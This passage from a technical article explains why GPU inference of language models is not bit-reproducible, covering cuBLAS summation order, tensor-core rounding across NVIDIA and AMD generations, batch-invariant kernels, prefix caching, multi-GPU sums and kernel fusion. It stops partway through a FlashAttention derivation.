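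Outsiders can work out cuBLAS's undisclosed summation order, with effort. Yang and colleagues profiled the library, tested it with chosen numbers, and recorded the parameters that fix the order, such as where cuBLAS splits K and how many products one instruction adds. They then used these descriptions to write Triton kernels, which matched cuBLAS bit for bit in every test on the H100, GB200 and GB300, in FP16, BF16 and FP8 (E4M3), except in cases affected by a bug they found in cuBLAS. The order is therefore simple enough that a short description of the kernel would let someone else repeat the computation on the same hardware.

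### What NVIDIA promises about repeatability

In the cuBLAS manual for release 13.3 (May 2026), NVIDIA promises that all routines from a given toolkit version return the same bits on every run, on GPUs with the same architecture and the same number of SMs. The SM condition makes sense for a library that divides work according to how many SMs are available. NVIDIA does not extend the promise across toolkit versions, and it lists three exceptions.

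- Several streams may be active at once. A stream is a queue of work for the GPU, and when queues run side by side, cuBLAS may pick different kernels depending on the temporary memory it assigns to them. Giving each stream its own memory restores repeatability.
- The library may be emulating 64-bit arithmetic with 8-bit integers, a recent option that makes such products faster. If it runs out of memory, it falls back to ordinary 64-bit routines, which round differently.
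- The programmer may have allowed atomic adds, which speed up a few routines, such as multiplying a symmetric matrix by a vector.

The promise covers only repetitions of the same call, so cuBLAS can keep it perfectly without being batch-invariant.

Programmers also have less control over the choice of kernel than they used to. The standard matrix routine once let them select one of 24 algorithms by number, but on Ampere and later GPUs this number has no effect. A separate interface, cuBLASLt, still lets a program choose an algorithm and reuse it.

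### Autotuning

An autotuner compiles one kernel with many combinations of tile size, thread count and split factor, times them all on the GPU being used, and keeps the fastest. Triton does this for any kernel whose programmer requests it, and repeats the search for each new input shape. A matrix product can have thousands of possible configurations, which all compute the same mathematical function but don't all return the same bits.

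This makes the result depend on measured running times. In the study of the three GPUs above, an autotuner with the same list of candidates chose the same configuration on the A100, L40S and H100 for only three of nine shapes. Repeating the search on a single GPU changed the winner for one shape in nine, because two candidates were almost equally fast and measurement noise decided between them. A program that tunes its kernels each time it starts can therefore give different results from run to run, even if every kernel it might choose is deterministic.

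cuBLAS has an experimental autotuning option too. It remembers the winner only in the program's current session with the library, so a new session may choose differently.

One remedy is to tune once and record the chosen configuration. Another, from Yang and colleagues, uses a checker that analyses the compiled code of each configuration and groups those that provably return the same bits. The autotuner then searches for the fastest configuration within a single group. The checker can place configurations that return the same bits in separate groups, although for matrix products it found exactly the right groups.

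### Testing the arithmetic inside a tensor core

Recording the kernel is not enough to reproduce a result on a different GPU, because the tensor cores may add differently. A typical instruction multiplies two 16×16 tiles and adds the product to a third, the accumulator, which holds the running sums. Each entry of the output is a sum of sixteen products and one accumulator value. NVIDIA doesn't document how the hardware adds these seventeen numbers, and software cannot change it.

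Badash and colleagues worked out the steps of tensor-core arithmetic for their system Hawkeye, which reproduces tensor-core results on an ordinary processor (CPU). They wrote kernels that call the tensor-core instruction directly, fed it carefully chosen numbers, and inferred the steps from the output. Roughly, the hardware finds the largest exponent in a group of terms, shifts the other terms to line up with it, drops the bits that fall off the end, adds what is left as integers, and converts the total back to a floating-point number. Their tests for FP16 on Ampere GPUs such as the A100 show the details.

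To find which terms the hardware adds together, the researchers filled a subset of the seventeen terms with copies of 2²⁰ and −2²⁰ that cancel, and set all other terms to 2⁻²⁰. They then repeated the run with zeros in the subset. If the hardware adds the subset separately, the large numbers cancel before the small ones are added, and both runs return the same bits. Otherwise, the small numbers are lost when added to the large ones, and the results differ. The researchers tried every possible subset, and on Ampere only the accumulator with the first eight products gave matching results. The hardware therefore adds those nine terms first, then adds the remaining eight products to the total.

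**Internal precision.** Two products of 1 and −1 cancel, and a third product is a small power of two. The researchers made the third product smaller until it disappeared from the result. The last value to survive was 2⁻²⁴, so the hardware keeps 24 bits after the binary point, counted from the largest term. (The paper counts the leading bit among the 24, but the test itself implies 24 bits after the point.)

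The hardware cuts off extra bits instead of rounding to the nearest value. The test used the same cancelling pair and a third product of 2⁻²⁵ + 2⁻²⁶, three quarters of the last bit. Rounding to nearest would have given 2⁻²⁴, but the result was 0. The hardware also truncates when it converts the final sum to FP32. Adding 3 to 2.25 × 2²⁴, where neighbouring FP32 numbers are 4 apart, left the number unchanged.

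The product 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25, or 1.125 × 2¹ in standard floating-point form. Converting the product to this form, called normalization, would raise its exponent by one and make every smaller term lose one bit. The researchers added 2.25, −2.25 and 2⁻²⁴, and the result retained 2⁻²⁴, so the hardware does not normalize products before adding them.

The last finding means that a tensor core's answer can depend on the factors even when all the products are equal. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) demonstrated this on the older V100 in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*. They added 2.25 and two products each equal to 2⁻²³. The result was 2.25 + 2⁻²² when they computed the 2.25 as 1.5 × 1.5, but only 2.25 when they computed it as 1 × 2.25.

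Within a single group, however, the order of addition doesn't affect the result, because the largest term determines which bits the hardware drops and integer addition is exact. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025), which models three generations of NVIDIA tensor cores for an automated theorem prover, reaches the same conclusion and confirms that these tensor cores don't normalize intermediate sums.

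### The same sixteen products on Ampere and Hopper

Hopper GPUs such as the H100 add the accumulator and all sixteen products in one group, and keep 25 bits after the binary point. Consider an accumulator of zero and these products:

- product 1 is 2²⁰ and product 2 is −2²⁰
- products 3 to 8 are zero
- products 9 to 16 are each 2⁻²⁰

The exact sum is 8 × 2⁻²⁰ = 2⁻¹⁷.

On Ampere, the first group contains the two large products, which cancel and leave 0. The second group contains this 0 and the eight small products. Its largest term is only 2⁻²⁰, so the addition loses no bits and the hardware returns 2⁻¹⁷.

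Hopper aligns all the terms to 2²⁰, and the last bit it keeps is worth 2²⁰⁻²⁵ = 2⁻⁵. Each small product is far below that and becomes zero before the large ones cancel, so the hardware returns 0.

Hopper is not less accurate in general, since it keeps an extra bit. The dot product of (65504, 1, −65504, 1) and (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001) shows the advantage of that bit. Badash and colleagues report a result of 0.0020 on an A100 and 0 on an L40S, but those two GPUs apparently don't differ in this way. According to the model Badash and colleagues give, both should return 0. All four products fall into the first group, and the largest has an exponent of 15, so the last bit kept is worth 2¹⁵⁻²⁴ = 2⁻⁹, or about 0.00195. Each 0.001 is smaller than that and is lost. Khattak and Mikaitis tested both GPUs and also found their FP16 arithmetic to be identical.

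A Hopper GPU would keep one more bit, worth about 0.00098. Each 0.001 would then be reduced to 0.00098, and the result would be 2⁻⁹, which prints as 0.0020. The published A100 value therefore matches the model's prediction for an H100, and the most likely explanation is a wrong label. In any case, the example is poor evidence that the A100 and L40S have different tensor-core arithmetic. When those two GPUs give different results, as they did on all seven cuBLAS products above, the more likely cause is the choice of kernel.

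### Blackwell and AMD

Khattak and Mikaitis modelled the tensor cores of eleven NVIDIA GPUs, including two from Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026) did the same for three generations of AMD's equivalent units in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*. The table gives their results for FP16 inputs and FP32 outputs.

| GPUs | Products added together | Bits kept after the point | Final rounding |
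|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 | 4 | 23 | Truncation |
| NVIDIA A100, L40S | 8 | 24 | Truncation |
| NVIDIA H100, H200, B200 | 16 | 25 | Truncation |
| AMD MI100 | 4 | All | To nearest |
| AMD MI210, MI250 | 2, then pairs of sums | FP32 rounding after each addition | To nearest |
| AMD MI300A, MI300X | 8, then the accumulator | 24 for the products | To nearest |

For 16-bit inputs, Blackwell behaves exactly like Hopper. These two generations should be the only ones in the table that lose the small terms in the sixteen-product example, because the others add products 9 to 16 separately from products 1 and 2.

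Hopper's and Blackwell's FP8 units both add 32 products at once, but Hopper's keep only 13 bits after the binary point, while Blackwell's keep 25. Suppose one product is 1 and the other 31 are each 2⁻¹⁴. Hopper drops all 31 and returns 1, whereas Blackwell returns about 1.0019. Even on one H100, the result can depend on the instruction, because an older alternative to the native FP8 instruction converts the inputs to FP16 and uses the more precise FP16 units.

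AMD's three generations differ from each other as much as from NVIDIA's. For example, the products 1, 2⁻²⁴, 2⁻²⁴ and 0 sum to exactly 1 + 2⁻²³, which FP32 can represent. The MI100 adds them exactly and returns that sum. The MI250 first adds 1 and 2⁻²⁴, which rounds to 1, and then adds the other 2⁻²⁴, which rounds to 1 again.

When the MI300 series shifts the accumulator to line up with a larger product, it rounds the accumulator down, towards minus infinity. Negating every term of a sum can therefore change the magnitude of the result as well as its sign. For example, adding a product of 1 to an accumulator slightly above 2⁻²⁴ gives 1, but reversing both signs gives −(1 + 2⁻²³).

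Some differences between GPUs' results are much larger than one bit. If two BF16 products are 2¹²⁸ and −2¹²⁸, each is too large for FP32, but their sum is zero. Ampere GPUs and the MI100 add them and return zero. The MI250 and MI300 convert them to infinities before adding them and return NaN.

Khattak and colleagues conclude that no software setting can make these matrix units produce identical results. A program that must produce the same bits on all of them has to avoid matrix units or emulate one in software. The researchers had no access to AMD's next generation, CDNA 4, so their models don't cover its arithmetic.

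These results also contradict an assumption by Yang and colleagues, who treat the sum inside one instruction as exact, with a single rounding at the end. That assumption would give 2⁻¹⁷ for the sixteen-product example on Hopper, where the other models give 0. Their kernels still matched cuBLAS, probably because both run on the same tensor cores and so drop the same bits. A CPU emulation of a GPU could not rely on the assumption.

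### Reproducing tensor-core results on a CPU

Badash and colleagues used their findings to build a CPU simulator, and its results matched those of real GPUs bit for bit on 100,000 randomly generated 16×16 tile products. The tests covered different GPU generations and number formats, including FP8. The team also reports perfect agreement on 4096×4096 matrices.

The simulator is slow. Multiplying two 4096×4096 matrices took between 41 and 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro, depending on the format and the GPU it imitated. A language model computes hundreds of matrix products in each pass through its layers. The researchers argue that an auditor has to repeat a computation only once, and that a faster version of the simulator could run on GPUs.

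Random tests can also miss rare behavior. A dot product of two sixteen-element FP8 vectors has about 10⁷⁷ possible inputs, so tests can cover only a tiny fraction of them. A user of Khattak and Mikaitis's model found inputs for which its output differed from a real GPU's. The cause was a special rule that the A100 applies when every BF16 product is extremely small. It aligns the terms to an exponent of −132 instead of the largest exponent present. Badash and colleagues found the same limit of −132 for Ampere, and −133 for Hopper. This agreement is good evidence that the models are close to complete, at least for NVIDIA's 16-bit formats.

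A checker using Hawkeye has to know which GPU model did the work, since the same inputs can give 2⁻¹⁷ on one and 0 on another. For products longer than one tile, the checker also needs to know how the kernel chained the tiles together, although Badash and colleagues describe the GPU model as the only requirement. The hardware aligns the running sum with the new products, so the size of the sum at each step affects how many bits those products lose. A checker who knows that the GPU was an A100, but not whether the kernel used split-K, can still get the wrong bits.

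Hawkeye also leaves out attention and convolution, and its creators have not yet built it into a complete model. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* presents a CPU emulator that its author checked on a full pass through a small Qwen model, including the attention layers. The emulator uses tensor-core models like those above, but it also has to reproduce the order in which each kernel sums along K and the points where it rounds to BF16. Attention also needs exponentials, which NVIDIA GPUs approximate in special hardware. The emulator looks these up in a four-gigabyte table of the GPU's outputs for every possible 32-bit input.

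## How server load, caches and GPU count change a model's output

A language model usually runs on a server that answers many users at once. Even if every kernel on that server has run-to-run determinism, a user who sends the same request twice can get two different answers, because the server's arithmetic also depends on conditions the user can't see. These are how many other requests are running, the order in which they arrived, what the server has cached from earlier requests, and how many GPUs share the work.

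Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove the variation. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token (a word or part of a word). At 0, the model uses greedy decoding, meaning it always takes the token with the highest score, so any difference between two greedy answers must start in the scores.

### The argument against thread timing

In a September 2025 article from Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He argued that the timing of GPU threads is not what makes language models' output vary. A common explanation is that threads finish in an unpredictable order and that rounded sums depend on order. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which He's article quotes, describes the order of a sum as a permutation "determined by thread scheduling".

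Timing can change a sum only if the kernel uses something like atomic adds. The forward pass of a language model rarely needs them, because there are usually enough rows for each SM to compute whole sums by itself. A server that receives the same set of requests will therefore compute exactly the same results.

A user controls only one request in a batch, and the number of other requests determines the batch size, so the user's result depends on how busy the server is. According to the article, results from servers that use CPUs or TPUs vary for the same reason.

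The claim about atomic adds has exceptions, such as the exllama kernel and mixture-of-experts systems that drop tokens based on arrival order. These exceptions don't affect the main argument, which depends only on ordinary deterministic kernels.

### A thousand answers to one prompt

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature 0, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different versions of the answer, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. After "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in", 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", so most of the 80 versions must have diverged later.

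With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. This alone doesn't rule out thread timing as a cause, because those kernels fix the order of every sum, which would also remove timing effects. *Where Greedy Evaluation Noise Comes From* (Ronan, 2026) gives better evidence from a test that kept the ordinary kernels and changed only the load. A vLLM server handling one request at a time reproduced every text. With 96 requests at once, whether the answer was correct differed between freshly started servers for 4.7% to 6.1% of questions. GPU threads run concurrently in both cases, so timing alone can't explain the difference.

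### How a last bit becomes a different text

The final layer of a language model gives every possible token a score, or logit. If two tokens' logits differ by d, one token is e^d times as probable as the other. Greedy decoding picks the token with the largest logit, so a small rounding difference changes the choice only when the top two are nearly tied.

Yuan and colleagues give an example from a model running in BF16. In one run, the probabilities were 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have". In another, they were 46.64% for "know" and 46.65% for "have", so the model chose a different word. The probabilities in the first run correspond to a gap of about 0.125 between the two words' logits. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart, so the two runs may have differed by a single rounding step.

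Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so once two runs have chosen different tokens, their later logits differ because the preceding text differs, not just because of rounding. Long answers are more likely to diverge because they contain more near-ties. If every token had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of changing, about 10% of 100-token answers would diverge, 63% of 1,000-token answers, and almost all 10,000-token answers.

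Models that reason at length before answering are therefore the most susceptible. In their NeurIPS 2025 study, Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding in twelve configurations, varying the GPU type (L40S or A100), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). The table gives the standard deviation across the twelve configurations for one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on two sets of mathematics problems.

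| Number format | Accuracy, AIME'24 | Accuracy, MATH500 | Answer length, AIME'24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 9.15 points | 1.04 points | 9,190 tokens |
| FP16 | 5.74 points | 1.12 points | 5,990 tokens |
| FP32 | 0 | 0.12 points | 0 |

AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so a single problem can shift accuracy by 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, accuracy barely changed in BF16, although more than 90% of the answers diverged at some point. In FP32, only 2.2% of them diverged.

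All three factors the researchers varied can change the order of additions regardless of thread timing, so the measurements fit He's explanation at least as well as the paper's own.

FP32 doesn't eliminate rounding differences, but it makes them much smaller than most gaps between logits, so it helps reproduce the same text but not the same bits. It also doubles memory use and running time. A compromise called LayerCast stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before using it. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged, and memory use was 34% lower than with full FP32.

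### Kernels with one summation order for every batch size

A batch-invariant model must compute every sum in the same order regardless of how many requests share the batch. Operations on single numbers usually need no change. Thinking Machines Lab replaced the kernels for normalization, matrix multiplication and attention, which all contain sums.

The normalization step, RMSNorm, divides each row of numbers by its root mean square, which requires summing the row's squares. Each row usually goes to one SM. A larger batch gives each SM several rows to process in turn, which leaves each row's sum unchanged. If there are fewer rows than SMs, an ordinary kernel may split a row across several SMs, which changes the order of the additions. The batch-invariant kernel keeps each row on one SM and leaves the spare SMs idle. The lost speed is tolerable because such small batches finish quickly.

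For matrix products, the solution is to compile one configuration, without split-K, and use it for every shape. This loses about 20% of cuBLAS's speed, and more for very small batches.

Attention is harder to make reproducible because it also sums over the tokens in the text, which a server can process in pieces of different sizes. The server first reads the prompt (prefill), often in several chunks, and then generates one token at a time (decode). It stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache. The 1,000th token must get the same sum whether the previous 999 tokens are already in the cache or are processed in the same pass.

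Some attention kernels group a sum differently depending on how many tokens are cached, because they process cached and new tokens separately. For example, if a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, 80 cached tokens take three blocks and 48 new ones take two, for a total of five. If all 128 tokens were new, they would fill four blocks, and the sum would be grouped differently. The batch-invariant version writes the new keys and values into the cache before attention begins, so the kernel always reads one continuous sequence.

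In the decode stage, each request has only one new token, so a GPU with few requests would be mostly idle unless the kernel split each token's long sum over keys among several SMs. Ordinary kernels use enough splits to fill the GPU, so the number of splits depends on the batch.

Even if the kernel always uses four splits, the same token's sum can be grouped differently depending on how many tokens are processed together. If the model generates token 1,000 by itself, there are 1,000 keys, and the splits end after keys 250, 500 and 750. If the server processes token 1,000 as part of a 1,200-token prompt, the splits end after keys 300, 600 and 900. With a fixed split size of 256 keys, the boundaries fall after keys 256, 512 and 768 in both cases, and a longer text only adds splits at the end.

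Servers may also have to change how they divide prompts. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains how SGLang, another widely used serving engine, does this. Suppose two prompts of 6,000 tokens are waiting and the engine processes up to 8,192 tokens at a time. It would normally take all of the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, so the point where it cuts the second prompt depends on the length of the first. With a split size of 2,048, that cut falls 144 tokens into a split. In deterministic mode, SGLang takes only 2,048 tokens of the second prompt and leaves the rest for the next pass.

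### The price of determinism

Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 short answers from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on one GPU. The default version of vLLM took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced the time to 42, which is still 62% longer than the default.

According to LMSYS, SGLang's deterministic mode, which came out the same month, was on average 34% slower than normal with two of its attention kernels. Those tests ran without prefix caching, which saves a lot of time by reusing work from earlier requests that began with the same text. A deterministic mode that can't use prefix caching therefore slows a server that normally relies on it by more than the measured percentage. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* page now lists prefix caching as compatible with FlashAttention 3, FlashAttention 4 and Triton attention, but not with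 FlashInfer. The mode also works at temperatures above 0. Each request can carry its own random seed, and repeating the request with the same seed always gives the same answer.

vLLM's documentation still describes its batch-invariant mode as a beta feature. It now covers NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 generation onwards, as well as some AMD and Intel hardware. The slowdown can be small. Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, measured about 4% with a 4-billion-parameter model on a consumer GPU, though other work was sharing the GPU and the figure is only indicative. On four data-centre GPUs, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, measured 10% to 33% for SGLang's batch-invariant kernels.

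Another way to reduce the slowdown is to enforce determinism only for the requests that require it. *LLM-42* (2026) does this by adapting speculative decoding, in which the server generates several draft tokens with little compute and then checks them in one pass. The method needs few new kernels, and other requests are not slowed down.

### Request order, restarts and compile caches

If batch-dependent arithmetic is the main cause of variation, batch-invariant kernels should remove almost all of it. Rane tested this with 3,380 questions from five benchmarks, submitting each benchmark's questions to vLLM together. With default kernels, restarting the program and repeating the requests in the same order changed 24.56% of the output texts, and shuffling the order changed 29.00%. Far fewer answers switched between right and wrong (1.38% and 1.72%, respectively), and overall accuracy stayed within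 one point.

Rane also tested seven features that should make no mathematical difference, including prefix caching and speculative decoding, by switching them on or off. Switching them changed about as many graded answers as shuffling did. In one arithmetic problem, all three restarts gave the correct answer, 26. With prefix caching, the first 46% of the text was the same, but then an extra word appeared in a sentence and the calculation ended at 13.

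In batch-invariant mode, the model produced the same texts, token for token, after every restart and shuffle and with each of the seven features. Batch-dependent arithmetic therefore accounted for all the variation on that machine. Storing the KV cache in FP8 still changed 58% of the texts, as expected, because it changes the numbers themselves and not just the order in which they are added.

Ronan's results on four Blackwell GPUs were more complicated. The table gives the share of 2,244 questions whose grade changed. The tests used default kernels and vLLM's offline engine.

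| What changed | Grades that changed |
|---|---|
| Restart only, three GPUs | 0 to 0.013% |
| Restart only, consumer RTX 5080 | 2.7% |
| Request order | 3.7% to 4.6% |
| Empty compile cache | up to 4.7% |
| GPU model | 3.8% to 5.0% |

Restarts affected output on the RTX 5080 but changed almost nothing on the other three GPUs. They also affected output on Rane's RTX 5070 Ti, another consumer card. One possible reason is limited memory, which can force the engine to interrupt requests and resume them later in different batches. Rane counted about 1,950 such interruptions per run, but neither study isolates their effect.

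The compile cache can also change a model's output, largely independently of batch size. vLLM compiles parts of a model when it first starts and saves the resulting kernels for reuse. If the cache is empty, vLLM compiles and tunes the kernels again and may choose different ones. Batch-invariant mode doesn't always prevent this. In that mode, three of Ronan's GPUs gave identical bytes, even across GPUs, because they share one table of pre-tuned kernels, but results from the fourth, a GB300, still depended on the state of its compile cache.

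Changing the compiled kernels can greatly change a model's output. *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (2026) describes a model that wrote plans for operating a computer. The researchers added two launch options that should not have affected its output, but vLLM then looked for its compiled kernels under a different name, found none, and tuned new ones. The share of valid plans fell from 88.1% to 18.3%, with the same weights, prompts and screenshots, and returned to exactly 88.1% when the researchers restored the original launch command. The entire drop depended on whether the model included one field near the start of each plan. Many prompts shared the same near-tie between including and omitting that field, so the rounding differences did not average out as they usually do.

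These effects can also distort comparisons between models. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) reports that changing only the serving engine can shift benchmark scores enough to change how models rank, and that recent papers rarely state which engine settings they used.

### Reusing the start of an earlier request

Prefix caching is especially useful for agents because they resend the whole conversation at each step of a task, so almost all of each request is already in the cache.

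Patodiya (2026) tested whether this changes what an agent does in *Same Request, Different Answer*. The test ran 80 tool-using tasks, each with about ten requests, on vLLM and llama.cpp, an engine popular for running models on personal computers. Requests were sent one at a time to rule out server load as a cause of any differences. With prefix caching off, repeated runs agreed on all 277,280 tokens and their probabilities, across ten combinations of engine, model and weight format.

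A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in llama.cpp behaved differently with caching on than with it off in 36.2% of tasks with 16-bit weights and 75.0% with four-bit weights. Those figures come from a single ordering of the tasks. A repeat with ten random orderings gave averages of 37.4% and 82.5%. In vLLM, the rates for two 16-bit models were 62.5% and 53.8%.

Recomputing a token's cached key and value can give slightly different results, probably because the number of tokens in each pass changes. When the model generates a token, it computes the key and value for that token alone. If the server later recomputes them from the full conversation, it processes many tokens together, often with a different kernel. Batching also affects results by changing the shape of the computation, but here the change happens within a single request. The cache then preserves the rounding differences. *Vega-Fafnir*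 (2026) points out that returning to one token at a time therefore doesn't give a clean reference result if the cache already contains values from larger passes.

Repeated runs with caching on can also differ from each other, because the second run starts with the cache left by the first. By default, llama.cpp keeps a second cache of whole conversations. Repeating a run changed the results of 31 of 80 tasks with this cache on, but only one with it off. That was the first task, which had started with an empty cache in the first run. When Patodiya restored the cache to the same state before each run, cached runs repeated exactly, though they still differed from uncached ones. Reproducing an answer produced with caching on therefore requires knowing the state of the cache as well as the request.

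The test also recorded how close the top two logits were in the uncached run. These are the results for four-bit weights.

| Gap between the top two logits | Tokens that changed |
|---|---|
| Below 0.03 | 5 of 9 |
| 0.03 to 0.1 | 14 of 33 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 22 of 90 |
| 0.3 to 1 | 20 of 246 |
| 1 to 3 | 4 of 629 |
| Above 3 | 0 of 8,038 |

Caching typically changed the gap by 0.16 with four-bit weights, compared with 0.028 with 16-bit weights. Near-ties were about equally common in both formats, with about 0.6% of tokens having a gap below 0.1. The extra divergence with four-bit weights seems to come from the kernels rather than the coarser weights. When Patodiya converted the four-bit weights back to a 16-bit format and ran them through the 16-bit kernels, divergence fell from 81.9% to 33.4%. The four-bit kernels round their inputs to 8 bits, which could amplify tiny differences, but the study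 did not test that step separately.

### Sums across several GPUs

Large models often run on several GPUs. Giving each GPU a different set of layers doesn't change any of the sums, but tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's weight matrix among the GPUs, can change them.

Zhang and colleagues describe two ways to divide a weight matrix among GPUs. If each GPU takes some of the columns, it computes some of the output entries completely, so the order of each sum needn't change. If each GPU takes some of the rows, it computes part of the sum for every entry, and the GPUs must then add their partial sums in a step called an all-reduce. This works like split-K, with whole GPUs in place of blocks. Engines usually follow a column-divided layer with a row-divided one, because each GPU then already holds the part of the first layer's output that it needs for the second.

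The number of GPUs therefore affects how the sum is grouped. In the earlier example with three significant digits, a single GPU that adds 1000, 4, 4 and 4 from left to right gets 1000. Two GPUs get 1010, because their partial sums are 1000 and 8. Four GPUs that add their numbers from left to right get 1000.

Even with batch-invariant kernels, a model's output can change with the number of GPUs. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on one, two, four and eight GPUs with three batch sizes each, twelve configurations in all. On the AIME'24 problems, ordinary kernels produced an average of twelve different texts per problem, and batch-invariant kernels still produced 7.87. With batch-invariant kernels, batch size made no difference on one or two GPUs, though one GPU gave different results from two. Batch size still mattered on four and eight GPUs. That makes eight distinct settings (one each for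 one and two GPUs, three each for four and eight), which is close to the measured average. With two GPUs, the order of the final addition doesn't matter because a + b equals b + a even after rounding.

vLLM now keeps the order of the all-reduce fixed in its batch-invariant mode, except for data whose size is not a multiple of 16 bytes. This removes the effect of batch size for a given number of GPUs, but a different number of GPUs still groups the sums differently.

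Zhang and colleagues get the same bits from any of these GPU counts by using one binary tree for the whole sum. If K consists of eight tiles, a single GPU adds tiles 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8, then adds those results in pairs, and then adds the last two. With two GPUs, each computes half of the tree and the all-reduce performs only the last addition. With four, each GPU adds one pair of tiles and the all-reduce does the rest. The tree is the same every time, and all twelve configurations produced identical texts. The tree and the batch-invariant kernels together made the model 22% to 63% slower.

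Reinforcement learning is one reason to want results that match in every bit. A model in training generates answers with one program, often on several GPUs, and a second program recomputes their probabilities to update the weights. If the two programs round differently, the update uses slightly wrong probabilities. In one experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the model's reward collapsed partway through training when nothing corrected for the mismatch, but not when the two programs agreed in every bit. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to solve school mathematics problems, and it got 73% correct with matching bits and 60% with ordinary kernels. These are individual training runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

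### GPUs shared between jobs

Providers sometimes run several jobs on one GPU to avoid leaving part of it idle. The number of SMs available to each job then varies over time. Some scheduling systems adapt by reshaping kernels, for example by changing the block size or how the work is divided. This can change how the sums are grouped, so one customer's result can depend on another customer's job, even if the batch size stays the same.

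*Determinism-Preserving GPU Spatial Sharing with VITAMIN-E* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids this. A kernel launch specifies a fixed set of blocks, which the GPU can run on many SMs at once or on a few SMs in several rounds. Vitamin-E leaves the launch unchanged and controls only which SMs the blocks may use. Each block performs the same additions wherever it runs, so a deterministic kernel stays deterministic.

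The researchers compared the two approaches on a simple sum and a split-K matrix product, with 1,000 trials of each. Reshaping changed the bits of both results, while Vitamin-E changed neither. They then repeated a single decoding step of a Llama model 100 times with SGLang in deterministic mode. Reshaping changed the chosen token five times, while Vitamin-E gave identical probabilities every time. Because this test covered only one step, it doesn't show how often ordinary text would change. The researchers also used their own imitation of reshaping rather than an existing scheduler.

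Vitamin-E added less than 1% to the time of a typical matrix product. But it doesn't yet work with CUDA graphs, which let a program launch many kernels with a single command. LMSYS found that CUDA graphs made SGLang's deterministic mode about 2.8 times faster on a small batch of requests, so giving them up would slow some servers far more than Vitamin-E's own overhead.

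## What kernel fusion does to intermediate values

The differences described so far come mainly from adding the same numbers in a different order. Kernel fusion can also change which numbers a program rounds. Because a fused kernel doesn't write its intermediate values to main GPU memory, a checker can't read them afterwards.

### Why programmers fuse kernels

Moving a number to or from main memory often takes longer than computing with it. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, put the memory speed of an A100 GPU at 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second. Its tensor cores can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or at least 150 in the time it takes to move one byte. A large matrix product comes close to using this capacity because it reuses each number many times. Adding two tables of 16-bit numbers entry by entry requires only one addition per six bytes moved, so the GPU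 spends nearly all its time waiting for memory.

If a program runs each operation as a separate kernel, every kernel writes its whole result to main memory and the next one reads it back. A fused kernel avoids this traffic by keeping each intermediate result on the chip until it is no longer needed.

Fusion also reduces the number of kernels, each of which takes at least a few microseconds. In *What Sets the Serving Speed of Looped Language Models?*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) counted the kernels used by Ouro, a small model that runs its 24 layers four times for each token. Generating one token took 5,689 kernels, most of them tiny. PyTorch used eight for a single normalization step.

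Fusion doesn't always make a kernel faster. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) describes a kernel written by GPT-5.5 that avoided four intermediate writes but ran at about a fifth of the baseline's speed. The matrix product took most of the time, and the kernel's version was presumably much slower than the library's. The paper also notes that fusion matters more in BF16, because matrix products run faster and memory traffic takes a larger share of the running time.

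Attention benefits from fusion because its intermediate values take up far more space than its inputs or output. For a text of 8,192 tokens, each attention head computes a score for every ordered pair of tokens, or 8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864 scores. At two bytes each, the scores take 128 MiB per head, or 4 GiB for 32 heads. The output has only 128 numbers per token and head, which take 64 MiB for all 32 heads.

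Unfused attention writes the scores to memory, reads them to compute the softmax (which turns scores into weights that sum to 1), writes the weights, and reads them to combine the values. These reads and writes move 16 GiB, which takes about 8.6 milliseconds at 2 terabytes per second. The two matrix products need about 1.1 trillion operations, which take 3.5 milliseconds at the A100's peak speed.

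Dao and colleagues measured the benefit of fusion on the forward and backward passes of attention in GPT-2 medium. Their fused kernel moved 4.4 GB of data instead of 40.3 GB and took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7, although it did 13% more arithmetic.

### The running softmax

A softmax seems to need every score before it can produce any weight. For one query with scores s₁, s₂, … and values v₁, v₂, …, attention returns

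o = Σ e^(sⱼ) vⱼ / Σ e^(sⱼ).

Programs first subtract the largest score from every score, because e^s overflows FP32 when s exceeds about 88.7. This divides the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, so the result doesn't change. But finding the largest score requires reading all of them.

*Online normalizer calculation for softmax* (2018) avoids a separate pass for the maximum by using the largest score so far and correcting the sum when a larger one appears. FlashAttention applies the same correction to a partial output. For each query, it keeps three quantities:

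- m, the largest score so far
- ℓ, the sum of e^(s − m) over the scores so far
- a, the sum of e^(s − m) v over the same scores

They start at −∞, 0 and 0. When a new tile of keys and values arrives, the kernel computes its scores and updates the three quantities:

m′ = max(m, largest new score)

c = e^(m − m′)

ℓ′ = c ℓ + Σ e^(s − m′)

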